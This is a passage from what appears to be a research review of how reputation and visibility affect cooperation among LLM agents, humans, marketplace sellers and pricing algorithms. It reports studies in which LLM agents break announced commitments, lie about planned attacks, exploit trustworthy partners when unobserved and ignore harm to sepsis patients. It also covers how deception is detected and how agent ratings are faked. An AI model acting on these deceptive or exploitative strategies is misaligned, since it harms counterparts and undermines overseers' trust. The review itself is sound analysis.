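The rest of the prompt may matter more. It describes each agent as self-interested, rational and "far-sighted". With gossip, donors read that the recipient will publish a permanent message about their act, while without gossip they read that nobody else will learn what they did. The two conditions therefore differ in what the prompt emphasises as well as in what agents can later read. The notice about publication might alone lead a donor to help in its first round.

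Mixing models could also have a large effect on cooperation. Agents that run the same model are likely to read a message in the same way and expect similar behaviour from each other. In a mixed group, a few defectors can provoke retaliation that gives other players bad records too, which Tewolde and colleagues suggest could spoil everyone's interactions.

The prompts, the form of the information and the mix of models in each group therefore seem the most likely causes, but neither study separates their effects. Running ALIGN's prompts and messages in groups of mixed models would be a useful next test.

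### Telling agents that others will see their acts

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such a notice more directly. Five small open models played single rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Half the prompts included a notice that the model's choice would be recorded and shown to future opponents, and the other half included a notice that it would be anonymous.

The public notice raised cooperation by 11.6 percentage points in three reasoning models and by 3.9 points in two instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow instructions without long step-by-step reasoning. These effects are small compared with those in ALIGN. No later round followed, so the models were responding only to the statement that somebody would see what they did, and could not learn whether a bad reputation had consequences.

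An opponent's reputation had a much larger effect. The reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with opponents who had high public scores than with those who had low ones, and the instruction-tuned models 37 points more often. So the models responded more to other agents' reputations than to their own. When their acts were private, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against opponents with the highest score, 5, than against those with a 4. Jung and colleagues suggest that the models were exploiting highly trustworthy partners when doing so carried no risk to their own reputation.

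The same study shows how much a prompt's wording can matter. In a 30-round game, the reasoning model Qwen3-8B cooperated 53 percentage points more with generous opponents than with exploitative ones. This difference grew to 80 points when the researchers added a one-sentence reminder that the best choice for one round may not give the highest total score. The reminder did not help an instruction-tuned model. ALIGN describes its agents as far-sighted, which could have a similar effect on models able to use that description.

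### Learning from records and selection among models

None of these experiments retrained the models. In SODE's single rounds, the agents only respond to a prompt. In CoopEval and ALIGN, they can also adapt to the record of earlier rounds, but they lose that adaptation when the next game starts with an empty record.

Populations can also change when people switch to more successful models. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, starting with equal shares of the six models. Average payoffs rose from 0.59 to 0.99 with repeated partners, and to almost exactly 1 with mediators and contracts. Without any mechanism, they fell from 0.07 to 0.02 as the more cooperative models disappeared. Models that others could exploit, or that failed to cooperate when doing so would have raised their payoffs, became less common, but no individual model learned anything.

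The researchers could not run this simulation for reputation, because players there change partners and so no pairing of models has a fixed payoff. Reputation's low score therefore describes one mixed population before any selection. It might rise after selection, as the score for repeated partners did, but CoopEval provides no evidence either way.

In Vallinder and Hughes's *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), agents played a donation game in which they could see information about their peers' recent behaviour, and strategies were passed from one generation to the next. Groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than those running Gemini 1.5 Flash, which earned more than those running GPT-4o. Results also varied between runs with the same model. Zhu and colleagues point out that the game had a fixed length, so cooperation was not an equilibrium. Any cooperation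 therefore needs an explanation other than fully rational concern for reputation.

### Plans, announcements and acts

When agents announce what they will do, others can check their honesty as well as their cooperation. Shi and colleagues compared agents' plans, announcements and actions in six games, including the Diner's Dilemma described earlier. They repeated every setting 20 times.

In the settings with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the breaches followed a private plan in which the agent wrote that it would announce one action and choose another. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everybody loses unless at least one player makes a sacrifice. Only 4.5% of its breaches there were planned, so it seems to have changed its choice after receiving the others' announcements. The private plans are themselves generated text, and may not show how the model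 reaches a decision.

No model was consistently honest or dishonest across games. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of its announcements in one game and 61.9% in another. Llama 4 Maverick broke between 10.2% and 98.6%, depending on the game. A model's reputation for honesty in one game may therefore be a poor predictor of its behavior in another.

Seeing each other's broken announcements did not always make the agents more honest. In a public goods game, GPT-5.2 broke almost all its announcements in the first round but only 1% in the ninth. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, the share it broke rose from 10% to more than 33% within five rounds. Shi and colleagues suggest that it learned to leave volunteering to others once they had shown they would do it.

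More honesty did not necessarily mean more cooperation. When one Claude agent joined four GPT agents in the Diner's Dilemma, both models at first announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one about 90% of the time. By the fourth round, all the agents were truthfully announcing the expensive dish. Their trust in each other, which measured only whether they kept their word, rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 on a five-point scale. But they ordered the expensive dish throughout, so their payoffs stayed at 2.00, the result of universal defection.

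A single Llama agent did much worse in such groups. It earned 0.82 per round among four GPT agents, which earned 2.37 each, and 0.02 among four Claude agents, which earned 2.62 each. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced they would, but they then ordered the expensive one. The gaps never closed, even though Llama could see each betrayal. A visible record does little to deter cheating if the victim keeps cooperating. Hearing the other announcements before making its own lowered Llama's payoffs further.

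### A record of broken promises

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps to show agents how honest others have been. Their game had 20 agents, all running GPT-5 mini. The agents built up industry and armies, attacked their neighbours and used up a shared natural resource. Before each turn, they could declare whom they planned to attack next, if anyone. In some runs, they also saw how often each neighbour's past declarations had been true.

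Without permission to lie, the agents acted differently from their declarations 44% of the time. The rate rose to 65% when the prompt said they could lie. Most false declarations were threats that the agent either did not carry out or carried out against someone other than the named target. Only 0.4% to 2% of declarations were promises of peace followed by an attack.

Showing agents the record of past honesty reduced these rare betrayals but barely changed the overall rate of false declarations. It also helped preserve the shared resource. When agents had no permission to lie, showing the record raised the share left at the end from 40% to 54%, although the number of attacks stayed almost the same.

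The 44% figure probably overstates deliberate lying. Agents declared an attack one turn ahead, and an agent that sensibly called it off because the target's strength had changed still counted as a liar. The record did not distinguish these changes of mind from planned deception, which may be one reason it had so little effect on the overall rate. Bhandary and colleagues also note that their agents respond to prompts and do not learn from one simulation to the next.

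### When others can withhold cooperation

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, assigned different personalities to agents that all ran Google's Gemma-3-12B. Neutral agents maximised their own payoffs, benevolent agents avoided exploiting others, and deceptive agents were told to mislead others. In each round of a Prisoner's Dilemma, agents could send a one-sentence message. The program reversed 10% of their choices at random, so a partner could not tell whether a single defection was intentional.

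After signaling that they would cooperate, deceptive agents failed to do so 84% of the time, compared with 1.1% for neutral agents and 0% for benevolent ones. This mostly shows that the model followed its instructions. The other agents' responses are more informative.

Messages helped the honest agents recover from mistakes. After both players had defected, a neutral agent returned to cooperation 9% of the time without messages and 22% with them. An agent could say that it hoped to cooperate again, and its partner had some reason to believe it. Partners of deceptive agents learned not to believe their messages, and both players ended up defecting.

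The researchers then used the average payoffs to simulate selection among the three personalities. They recalculated the result 2,000 times from resampled games. Without messages, a population of deceptive agents was stable in 26% of these samples. With messages, deceptive agents died out, and benevolent agents usually took over.

The result reversed in a game with a shared benefit. Four agents could each harvest apples or clean up pollution, and cleaning kept apples growing for everybody. They could see who had harvested and who had cleaned in recent rounds. The table shows payoffs per round in groups with one deceptive agent.

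| Other three agents | Messages | Deceptive agent | Each other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | No | 3.76 | 2.14 |
| Benevolent | Yes | 7.13 | 1.38 |
| Neutral | No | 3.92 | 2.03 |
| Neutral | Yes | 7.87 | 1.21 |

When the agents could send messages, the deceptive agent promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested. The others cleaned more often than they did without messages, which left more apples for the deceptive agent. Unlike a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma, who can stop cooperating with one particular partner, the honest agents could not keep the deceptive agent away from the apples, and cleaning less would have hurt everyone. Tirapongprasert and colleagues add that no single agent had a particular reason to call out the cheat in a public discussion.

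The study also tested whether an observer could have predicted the deception. A classifier based on the words in the deceptive agents' private reasoning did no better than chance at telling planned defections from accidental ones, while one based on the model's internal activity separated them perfectly. However, the comparison included only 25 accidental defections, and the researchers recorded the internal activity as the model was stating its choice, so the classifier may simply have detected which act the model was about to name. Shi and colleagues' agents, by contrast, often wrote down their deceptive plans, but they had been asked to state a private plan before every announcement.

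### Noticing a problem without acting on it

Even agents that share a goal may fail to respond to a problem they have noticed. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. It built on *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues). All agents in a team ran the same Anthropic model.

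One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000, but no program could do both. Teams of agents tended to build programs that missed more cases than single agents' programs did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about 1 point.

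This isolates one step between detection and punishment, which is that somebody has to act on what they have seen. It is not cheating, because no agent gained at another's expense. Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams using Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents.

Srinivasan and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much of the gap these behaviours could explain. Across all the models, single agents caught 24.1 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. The estimated gap shrank as the researchers accounted for each behaviour in turn:

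| Behaviours accounted for | Remaining gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 24.1 |
| Testing | 18.4 |
| Testing and noticing harm | 16.8 |
| Testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it | 3.9 |

The largest drop, 12.9 points, came from whether any agent tried to fix the problem. Failing to notice it seems to have mattered less, although the regression cannot prove what caused the gap. Agents that did notice harm sometimes ignored it, justified it or left it to another agent, often because it lay outside their assigned part of the program. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, the psychological term for bystanders each leaving an emergency to the others. The explanation worked less well for a second task, a news recommender, where these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models.

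The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. In the sepsis task, this combination raised the share of cases caught by 31.8 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. A group chat and extra reviews did not reliably help, nor did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety.

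## Human experiments and working marketplaces

People learn from rewards and penalties too, and most of the field evidence on reputation comes from their markets. In a laboratory, researchers can keep a game the same and change only who sees what. They lack that control in marketplaces, but sellers there have real money at stake and years to find ways around a reputation system.

### Accurate, noisy and private signals

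Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, varied what pairs of people could see in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each game had a 90% chance of continuing after every round, and people changed partners between games. Under perfect monitoring, players saw their partner's choices. Under public monitoring, each choice produced a signal that was wrong 10% of the time, and both players saw both signals. Under private monitoring, each player saw only the signal about their partner. Average payoffs were identical in all three versions, and the researchers added random variation to the payoffs under perfect monitoring to match the other two.

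The 2015 version of Aoyagi and colleagues' paper gives these cooperation rates for the last four games of each session:

| Monitoring | Participants | First round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 66 | 65% | 46% |
| Public, noisy | 68 | 73% | 58% |
| Private, noisy | 72 | 61% | 46% |

Over all rounds, people cooperated significantly more with noisy public signals than with perfect information. Cooperation under private monitoring did not differ significantly from either.

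They managed this by becoming more lenient. If players with public signals had stopped cooperating forever after one bad signal, false alarms would have ended cooperation in 19% of the rounds in which it was still going, and payoffs would have averaged only 0.37 on a scale from 0 for mutual defection to 1 for full cooperation. Instead, the most common cooperative strategies under noisy monitoring tolerated a single bad signal, unlike those under perfect monitoring. People with private signals were less willing than those with public signals to resume cooperation after punishing a partner.

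No version of the experiment hid choices completely. Even private monitoring gave players a 90% accurate signal about a partner they would probably meet again. After each game, the researchers also showed both players everything that had happened, so they could learn how their partners had really behaved. The experiment is good evidence that people can cope with imperfect information, but it does not test what they do with no information at all.

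Cooperation was much more fragile when people changed partners every round and saw only their own games. Aoyagi and colleagues describe an experiment by Duffy and Ochs (2009) in which groups could not sustain cooperation under these conditions, even when the groups were small enough that contagion should in theory have deterred defection.

### Giving a record consequences

In *Reputation helps solve the ‘tragedy of the commons’*, Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck (2002) had 114 students play two games in 19 groups of six. In a public goods round, each student could pay 2.50 German marks into a pool, which the researchers doubled and split equally among the six, so contributors got back only 0.83 marks from their own payment. In a donation round, a donor could give up 2.50 marks so that another student gained 4. The students played under pseudonyms, and donors saw how the recipient had acted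 in both games.

Ten groups alternated between the games, and their contributions to the pool stayed high for all eight public goods rounds. The other nine played the eight public goods rounds first, and their contributions fell. In the alternating groups, donors were more likely to refuse to give to students who had just refused to contribute.

All the groups then played four more public goods rounds. The researchers told ten of them that no more donation rounds would follow, and contributions in those groups fell. Contributions held up in the other nine groups, where students still had reason to protect their reputations.

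The screen showed every contribution in every group, so these differences come from what other players could do with the information. Contributions declined in the groups that played the public goods rounds first, even though everyone could see who had refused to contribute.

In a later experiment, Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2004, *Strategic investment in reputation*) varied visibility by giving each student two names. Donors then saw the public goods decisions a student had made under one name, but not those made under the other. The researchers expected students to contribute less under the hidden name, and found that students used different strategies for the two. Since the same people made both kinds of decision, differences in personality cannot explain the result.

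People can also learn about others' records second-hand. Sommerfeld, Krambeck and colleagues (2007) compared gossip with direct observation in 14 groups of nine people in *Gossip as an alternative for direct observation in games of indirect reciprocity*. Sommerfeld and colleagues reviewed this evidence a year later in *Multiple gossip statements and their effect on reputation and trustworthiness* and concluded that gossip can transmit a reputation but also has strong potential for manipulation.

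### Names that cost nothing

Participants in laboratory experiments keep the same pseudonym throughout, but an online seller can often discard a bad reputation by opening a new account. *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms* points out that users of sharing platforms may be unable to check each other's identities in person before agreeing to a deal.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed a large population whose members meet at random and can change their names. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from players with established reputations, because a cheat who takes a new name must go through that treatment again. Honest newcomers must accept it too, and Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium can sustain significantly more cooperation than this arrangement does when players occasionally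 make mistakes.

The donation game gives an idea of how large the dues have to be. With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, an established cooperator's future is worth 20. Suppose that a new name has to wait D rounds before its owner can give or receive help. A newcomer's future is then worth 20 × 0.9ᴰ. If a monitor catches each defection with probability p and never raises a false alarm, a cheat that can change names will cooperate only if

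0.9p × 20(1 − 0.9ᴰ) ≥ 1.

| Detection rate p | Shortest sufficient wait | Value of a newcomer's future |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 round | 18.0 |
| 50% | 2 rounds | 16.2 |
| 20% | 4 rounds | 13.1 |
| 10% | 8 rounds | 8.6 |

With permanent names, a detection rate of 10% would have been enough to deter defection without any waiting. With free names, deterring defection means making newcomers wait, and honest ones lose more than half the value of joining. Waiting alone may not work, because a cheat can register spare names in advance and let them age.

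An entry fee would avoid that problem, but at a detection rate of 10% it would have to be about 11.1, also more than half the value of joining. A refundable deposit is cheaper for honest agents because they get it back. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) includes such deposits in a model of AI agents that can abandon their identities. In this model, a deposit gives an agent more to lose by cheating but can also make honest work more expensive, which affects how much effort the agent puts into it.

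In their model, a good reputation can also be dangerous. Customers entrust more business to an agent with a high rating and a long history, so it can steal more, although it also has more to lose if it cheats. If the agent can quickly rebuild a reputation under a new name, it may do best to wait until customers trust it with a large amount and then steal part of it.

### Reviews and retaliation

Even when traders keep the same names, other customers usually learn about bad service only if someone reports it. eBay originally let buyers and sellers rate each other, so a seller could punish a buyer's complaint with a bad rating. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels studied this kind of reciprocity, which distorts what people report, in laboratory experiments for *Engineering Trust* (2013). Changing how feedback flowed through the system made reputations more accurate, increased trust and made trade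 more efficient.

In May 2008, eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Buyers who no longer feared retaliation might complain more about the same service, so comparing complaint counts before and after the change would not show whether sellers behaved better.

Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market transparency, adverse selection, and moral hazard*, solved this problem with a separate set of ratings. eBay published these detailed seller ratings only as moving averages, so sellers could not tell which buyer had given them a low score. This let Klein and colleagues measure changes in seller behaviour across the reform. Buyers became significantly more satisfied, but sellers did not leave the market at a higher rate. In an earlier version of the paper, they report that the gains were especially large for sellers who had poor ratings before the change, although these sellers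 still scored below the others afterwards. They conclude that bad sellers preferred improving to leaving.

Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan examined the same reform in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study* and reached a different conclusion. They attribute 49% to 77% of the improvement to low-quality sellers leaving or losing market share, and the rest to sellers providing better service.

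An example shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. Suppose 80% of purchases are from good sellers, who fail customers 2% of the time, and 20% are from bad sellers, who do so 20% of the time. Overall, 5.6% of purchases go wrong. Any of these changes would reduce the figure to 3.8%:

| Change | Failures by bad sellers | Bad sellers' share of purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Bad sellers improve | 11% | 20% |
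| Half the bad sellers leave, and good sellers take over their sales | 20% | 10% |
| Buyers move half their purchases from bad sellers to good ones | 20% | 10% |

These changes look the same in market averages. Following individual accounts helps, but an account that disappears may belong to a cheat who has returned under another name. Sellers can also get better ratings by avoiding difficult customers. The two eBay studies used data on individual sellers but reach different conclusions about how much of the improvement came from sellers leaving. Both conclude that the market improved and that at least some sellers changed their behaviour.

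### Ratings that keep rising

Buyers may avoid giving bad ratings even when sellers cannot retaliate. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found that average seller ratings had risen substantially in five online marketplaces. Better service could explain part of the rise, but in a 2017 version of the work, *Reputation in the Long-Run*, Filippas and colleagues attributed at least 35% to 45% of the rise in one marketplace to raters applying lower standards.

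Their explanation is that raters dislike harming sellers, and whether a score harms a seller depends on how future customers interpret it. If the average is four stars out of five, a rater who wants to be kind gives at least four. The average rises, a four starts to look like criticism, and later raters who want to be kind have to give a five. Eventually most sellers have the highest score, and the ratings no longer distinguish good service from mediocre.

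When one marketplace introduced a new feedback system, raters were candid while their feedback was private, but scores began to inflate once it became public. A score can deter bad service only if it can harm the seller, but Filippas and colleagues point out in a 2020 draft that raters inflate scores to avoid causing that harm. In the terms used earlier, the detection rate falls because witnesses stop reporting what they saw. A rising average rating is therefore weak evidence that sellers are behaving better.

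### Reputation records of deployed AI agents

AI agents now trade services with each other, and some of their records are public. In January 2026, developers launched ERC-8004, a standard for identifying and rating agents on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. It has separate registries for identities, ratings and independent checks of an agent's work.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected the identities and ratings on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. It flagged reviewers as coordinated if the money in their accounts traced back to the same source.

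| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

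Most registered agents were placeholders, and most ratings showed no sign that the reviewer had ever dealt with the agent. The share of coordinated reviewers may be overestimated, because a platform can fund accounts for many unrelated users. But the other reviewers also rarely provided evidence. On Base, only 6.2% of all reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment that agents normally use.

The registry accepts almost any number as a rating and can return a plain average. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would not help much, because one extra perfect score could lift the median agent's average to 90. Submitting a rating on Base cost $0.0027, while the median agent had received $0.70 in payments. An agent's owner cannot rate it directly but can use a second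 account.

Other records of these agents have similar limits. OB-David found in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* that more active agents on Ethereum had better reputations, but could not establish that either caused the other. Reputation may attract customers, activity may attract ratings, or busy owners may do more to promote their agents.

### Payments as evidence

Payments are harder to fake than ratings if the money has to go to someone else. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) analysed 66 million payments made through x402, a system that lets software pay for online services automatically. The payments came from 162,882 buyers over 157 days and totalled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent. The researchers worked at Circle, which issues the digital currency used for most of these payments and so has an interest in the market's success.

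Counting a provider's customers is easy to manipulate, because a provider can open many accounts and pay itself. Ramji and colleagues instead start from providers the buyer already uses. Suppose a buyer has spent $5 with provider P. Another customer has spent $2 with P and $10 with an unfamiliar provider, Q. This connection gives Q a score of at most $2, the smallest of the three amounts. If that customer is secretly Q's owner, the $10 payment costs the owner almost nothing, but the $2 goes to P.

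The researchers tested more flexible versions of this rule on 813 buyers. The best predictor's top-ranked provider was the one the buyer chose next for 23.6% of buyers, compared with 3.7% when providers were ranked by number of customers. Manipulating the best predictor's ratings cost a simulated attacker 20% of what the buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% for a standard method that recommends what similar customers use.

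These tests measure how well the system predicts purchases and resists fake customers, but not whether the chosen providers did good work or whether any provider behaved better because of its score. The method assumes the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already uses, so it offers little protection against a trusted provider that starts to cheat.

### Audits

An independent audit can find bad work that customers miss, but it is expensive relative to small payments. Ramji and colleagues give a minimum evaluation fee of $1, compared with a typical payment of one cent. Identity checks can be cheaper over many transactions, but they don't show how well an agent works.

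Random audits would reduce the cost. If each audit costs $1, auditing one payment in 1,000 adds a tenth of a cent per payment, or 10% of a one-cent sale. But to deter a provider that could keep the cent without doing the work, the penalty for being caught would have to be at least $10, even if audits never missed cheating. The median agent on Base had received only $0.70 in total, so losing future business would rarely be a large enough penalty, and the provider would need to post a deposit.

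Such audits have hardly begun in ERC-8004. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) describes the standard's registry for independent checks as not yet meaningfully populated, and Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of it on the three main networks. They did not study whether manipulated ratings caused financial losses. This field data measures the records themselves, payments and simulated attacks, but not whether reputations make deployed agents more honest or their customers better off.

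### Copies, restarts and updates

The human findings that depend on incentives are the most likely to carry over to artificial agents. An agent that can easily restart under a new name has the same reason as a human seller to abandon a name with a bad reputation, and software can create names much faster. Reviewers that could face retaliation have a reason to stay silent whether or not they are human. It is harder to extend the leniency of people in Aoyagi and colleagues' experiment to artificial agents, since it may depend on habits that those agents lack. Rating inflation may or may not carry over. Artificial reviewers may give low ratings even when these harm a seller, but the chat models in the ALIGN gossip experiments mostly gave neutral reports of donors who had defected.

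The eBay results also depend on sellers noticing their ratings and changing what they do. An AI agent that does not learn from its ratings will keep behaving as before unless its operator changes it. Customers who see the cheating can still reduce the harm by going elsewhere, much as Q-learners with witnesses could choose other partners. Customers may move faster than they do between human sellers, because a successful agent can copy itself to serve every new customer.

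Observers can also pool evidence across copies of an agent. If 1,000 copies each do one job a day and cheat on 1% of jobs, a shared record will contain about ten cases on the first day. With separate records, each copy would work for 100 days on average before its first recorded case. Pooling works only if observers know which names belong to copies of the same agent and the copies have similar instructions and tools.

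An agent's behavior can change while its identity stays the same. Under ERC-8004, an agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer, and either the old or the new owner can replace the software behind it. A developer could build up a good record with an honest version and then switch to one that cheats. A market could prevent this by giving every new version a new record, but then a developer who fixes a fault would be treated as a newcomer again.

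## What a single self-play run can and cannot show

Before an agent has a record with real customers, its developer has to judge it from tests, and self-play is one of the easiest. If one self-play run ends with every agent cooperating, then cooperation can occur in that game with that learning method and those settings. This is enough to refute a claim that such agents never cooperate, but one run cannot show how often cooperation would occur, what caused it or how long it would last.

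### Why the next run may end differently

Most of these games have several equilibria, and chance can decide which one the agents reach. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* identifies three strategies that two Q-learners can settle on: always defecting, Pavlov and lose-shift. All three can be subgame-perfect equilibria, so a run that ends in Pavlov doesn't rule out defection in the next one.

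The outcome also depends on starting values and exploration. The Q-learners with no information about the past kept cooperating only if they began with high expectations and explored little. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, describes work in which price-setting Q-learners did not collude at all if they explored enough.

Copies of an agent share its conventions, but agents from separate runs may not. Some of Anastassacos and colleagues' learners settled on opposite meanings for the same reputation labels. Two runs that differ in this way can both end in full cooperation, yet agents from one might refuse to cooperate with agents from the other.

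A self-play run may also have no agent that persistently defects. If no agent defects, there is nothing to punish, so an agent that would retaliate leaves the same record as one that would help anybody.

Finally, a run may stop before cooperation breaks down. A short run of Hutter's simple learners, for example, would not have shown their cooperation declining. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, trained agents that kept learning from a store of past experiences. Agents that had learned to punish price cuts tended to remember how until all the experiences in the store were identical. Long periods of undisturbed cooperation could therefore make agents forget the punishment that protects it.

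### How many runs are enough

Let p be the probability that a run with given settings ends in cooperation. If the runs are independent, the chance that all n of them cooperate is pⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all cooperative | Lower bound on the probability of cooperation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 20 | 86% |
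| 59 | 95% |

After one cooperative run, the true probability of cooperation could still be as low as 5%, at 95% confidence. CoopEval ran each combination three times, which raises that lower bound to 37% if all three runs were cooperative. Leung and colleagues ran 20 simulations per condition, enough to raise it to 86% if all 20 were.

Comparing two conditions also takes several runs. Suppose agents cooperate in all three runs with visible cheating and in none of three runs with hidden cheating. If visibility made no difference, any three of the six runs would be equally likely to be the cooperative ones. There are 20 ways to choose three runs from six, and two of them separate the conditions completely, one in each direction. The probability of a split this extreme would therefore be 2/20 = 0.10. This is the two-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test, and it is not significant by the usual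 standard of 0.05. With five runs per condition and the same complete split, there are 252 ways to choose the cooperative runs, and the p-value falls to 2/252 = 0.008.

Real differences between conditions are rarely clear-cut, and smaller ones take more runs to detect. If the true cooperation rates are 90% with visible cheating and 50% without it, an experimenter needs about 25 runs per condition for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the true rates are 90% and 80%, the experimenter needs about 220 runs per condition.

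These calculations assume that the researcher reports every run and decides in advance what counts as cooperation. If agents cooperate in only one run in ten, a researcher who tries 20 random starting points has an 88% chance of seeing cooperation at least once. Published averages can also hide differences between runs. An average cooperation rate of 60% over five runs could mean that agents cooperated 60% of the time in each, or that three runs ended in full cooperation and two in full defection.

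### Rounds and agents are not extra runs

A population of 30 agents that each make 10,000 decisions produces 300,000 data points, but they all come from one random starting point. Each agent learns from what the others do. If an early accident makes several agents defect, their partners learn to defect too, and the later decisions of both groups reflect the same accident.

A standard formula gives a sense of how much information is lost. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two agents in the same run, m agents are worth about

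m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent observations. With 30 agents and ρ = 0.5, this is 30/15.5, or about 1.9. If all the agents in a run always end up behaving alike, ρ = 1 and the 30 agents are worth one observation. More rounds give a more precise measurement of this run and show whether its cooperation lasts, but they don't show where another run would end.

### Pricing algorithms

Many runs can show how often agents cooperate without showing why, as in research on pricing algorithms. Two sellers can both earn more by charging high prices, but each can gain for a while by undercutting the other. Economists call cooperation of this kind collusion, and it harms customers.

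Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let pairs of Q-learners choose among 15 prices. Each learner remembered both sellers' last prices, which gave it 225 possible situations and 3,375 Q-values. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions per experiment and continued each until neither learner's preferred choices had changed for 100,000 periods. They measured the outcome by the profit gain:

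(actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The gain is 0% if the sellers compete fully and 100% if together they earn as much as a monopolist. It averaged 85% in the main experiment and between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning and exploration rates. It also stayed well above 70% when the researchers changed the starting Q-values, even when they based those values on a rival that always charged the competitive price. The high prices in this setting were therefore not a chance result of one run.

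But the sessions differed in how they reached those profits. In 28% of them, both sellers settled on the same constant price. In 37%, they settled on different constant prices, and in the rest, prices cycled. Only about half the sessions ended with both sellers playing a best response to each other along the path they had settled on.

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price for one period. The rival then cut its own price. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival's next price was about 1.54, whatever the size of the original cut. Prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. In over 95% of cases the forced cut lowered the seller's total discounted profit, typically by 3% to 4%. The researchers concluded that the learners had discovered how to punish undercutting.

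They also tested learners that could not have used punishment. Learners without memory could not respond to past prices, and their profit gain was only slightly above what the coarse price grid alone would produce. Learners that cared little about the future also did poorly, with a gain of 16% at a discount factor of 0.35.

### When sellers cannot see who cheated

In *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021) made cheating harder to see. Their two sellers chose how much to produce, and the market price was demand minus total output. Each seller would produce 100 units under competition but 75 under full collusion. In the main experiment, demand was randomly 290 or 310, and sellers saw only the last market price. If both produced 75 and demand was low, the price was 290 − 150 = 140. If demand was high and one of them cheated by producing 95,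 the price was again 310 − 170 = 140, so the other seller could not tell cheating from low demand by the price alone.

The researchers compared four conditions, with 1,000 sessions in each. The table shows average profit gains.

| What sellers saw | Constant demand | Random demand |
|---|---|---|
| Both sellers' outputs | 84.2% | 79.7% |
| Market price only | 89.6% | 76.3% |

Comparing only the two conditions with random demand suggests that hiding outputs lowered the gain by 3.5 percentage points. But when demand was constant, sellers that saw only the price did better than those that saw outputs. They could infer just as much about cheating from the price, and they had fewer situations to learn about. Allowing for this advantage gives an estimated effect of (89.6 − 76.3) − (84.2 − 79.7), or about 8.9 points.

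With larger swings in demand, the same calculation gives an effect of nearly 18 points, although the paper reports about 17. By the paper's formula for ambiguity, a seller could no longer work out its rival's output at about 70% of possible prices, yet the profit gain was still 72%.

On average, sellers increased output after a low price and then gradually reduced it, whether cheating or weak demand had caused the low price. This resembles the temporary punishments in theories of collusion under imperfect monitoring. But profits stayed high even when cheating was hard to see, so the experiment gives only limited support to the idea that the visibility of cheating sustained them.

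### High prices without punishment

Agents that learn at the same time can also cooperate by mistake. Suppose two Q-learners with no memory play the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a learning rate of 0.1 and γ = 0. At first both choose at random, so each estimates that defecting is worth 2.5 and cooperating 1.5. Both therefore start to defect, but they earn only 1 each per round, so their estimates for defection fall. After 11 rounds these estimates drop below 1.5, and both learners switch to cooperation together. They then earn 3 each per round, and their estimates for cooperation rise towards 3.

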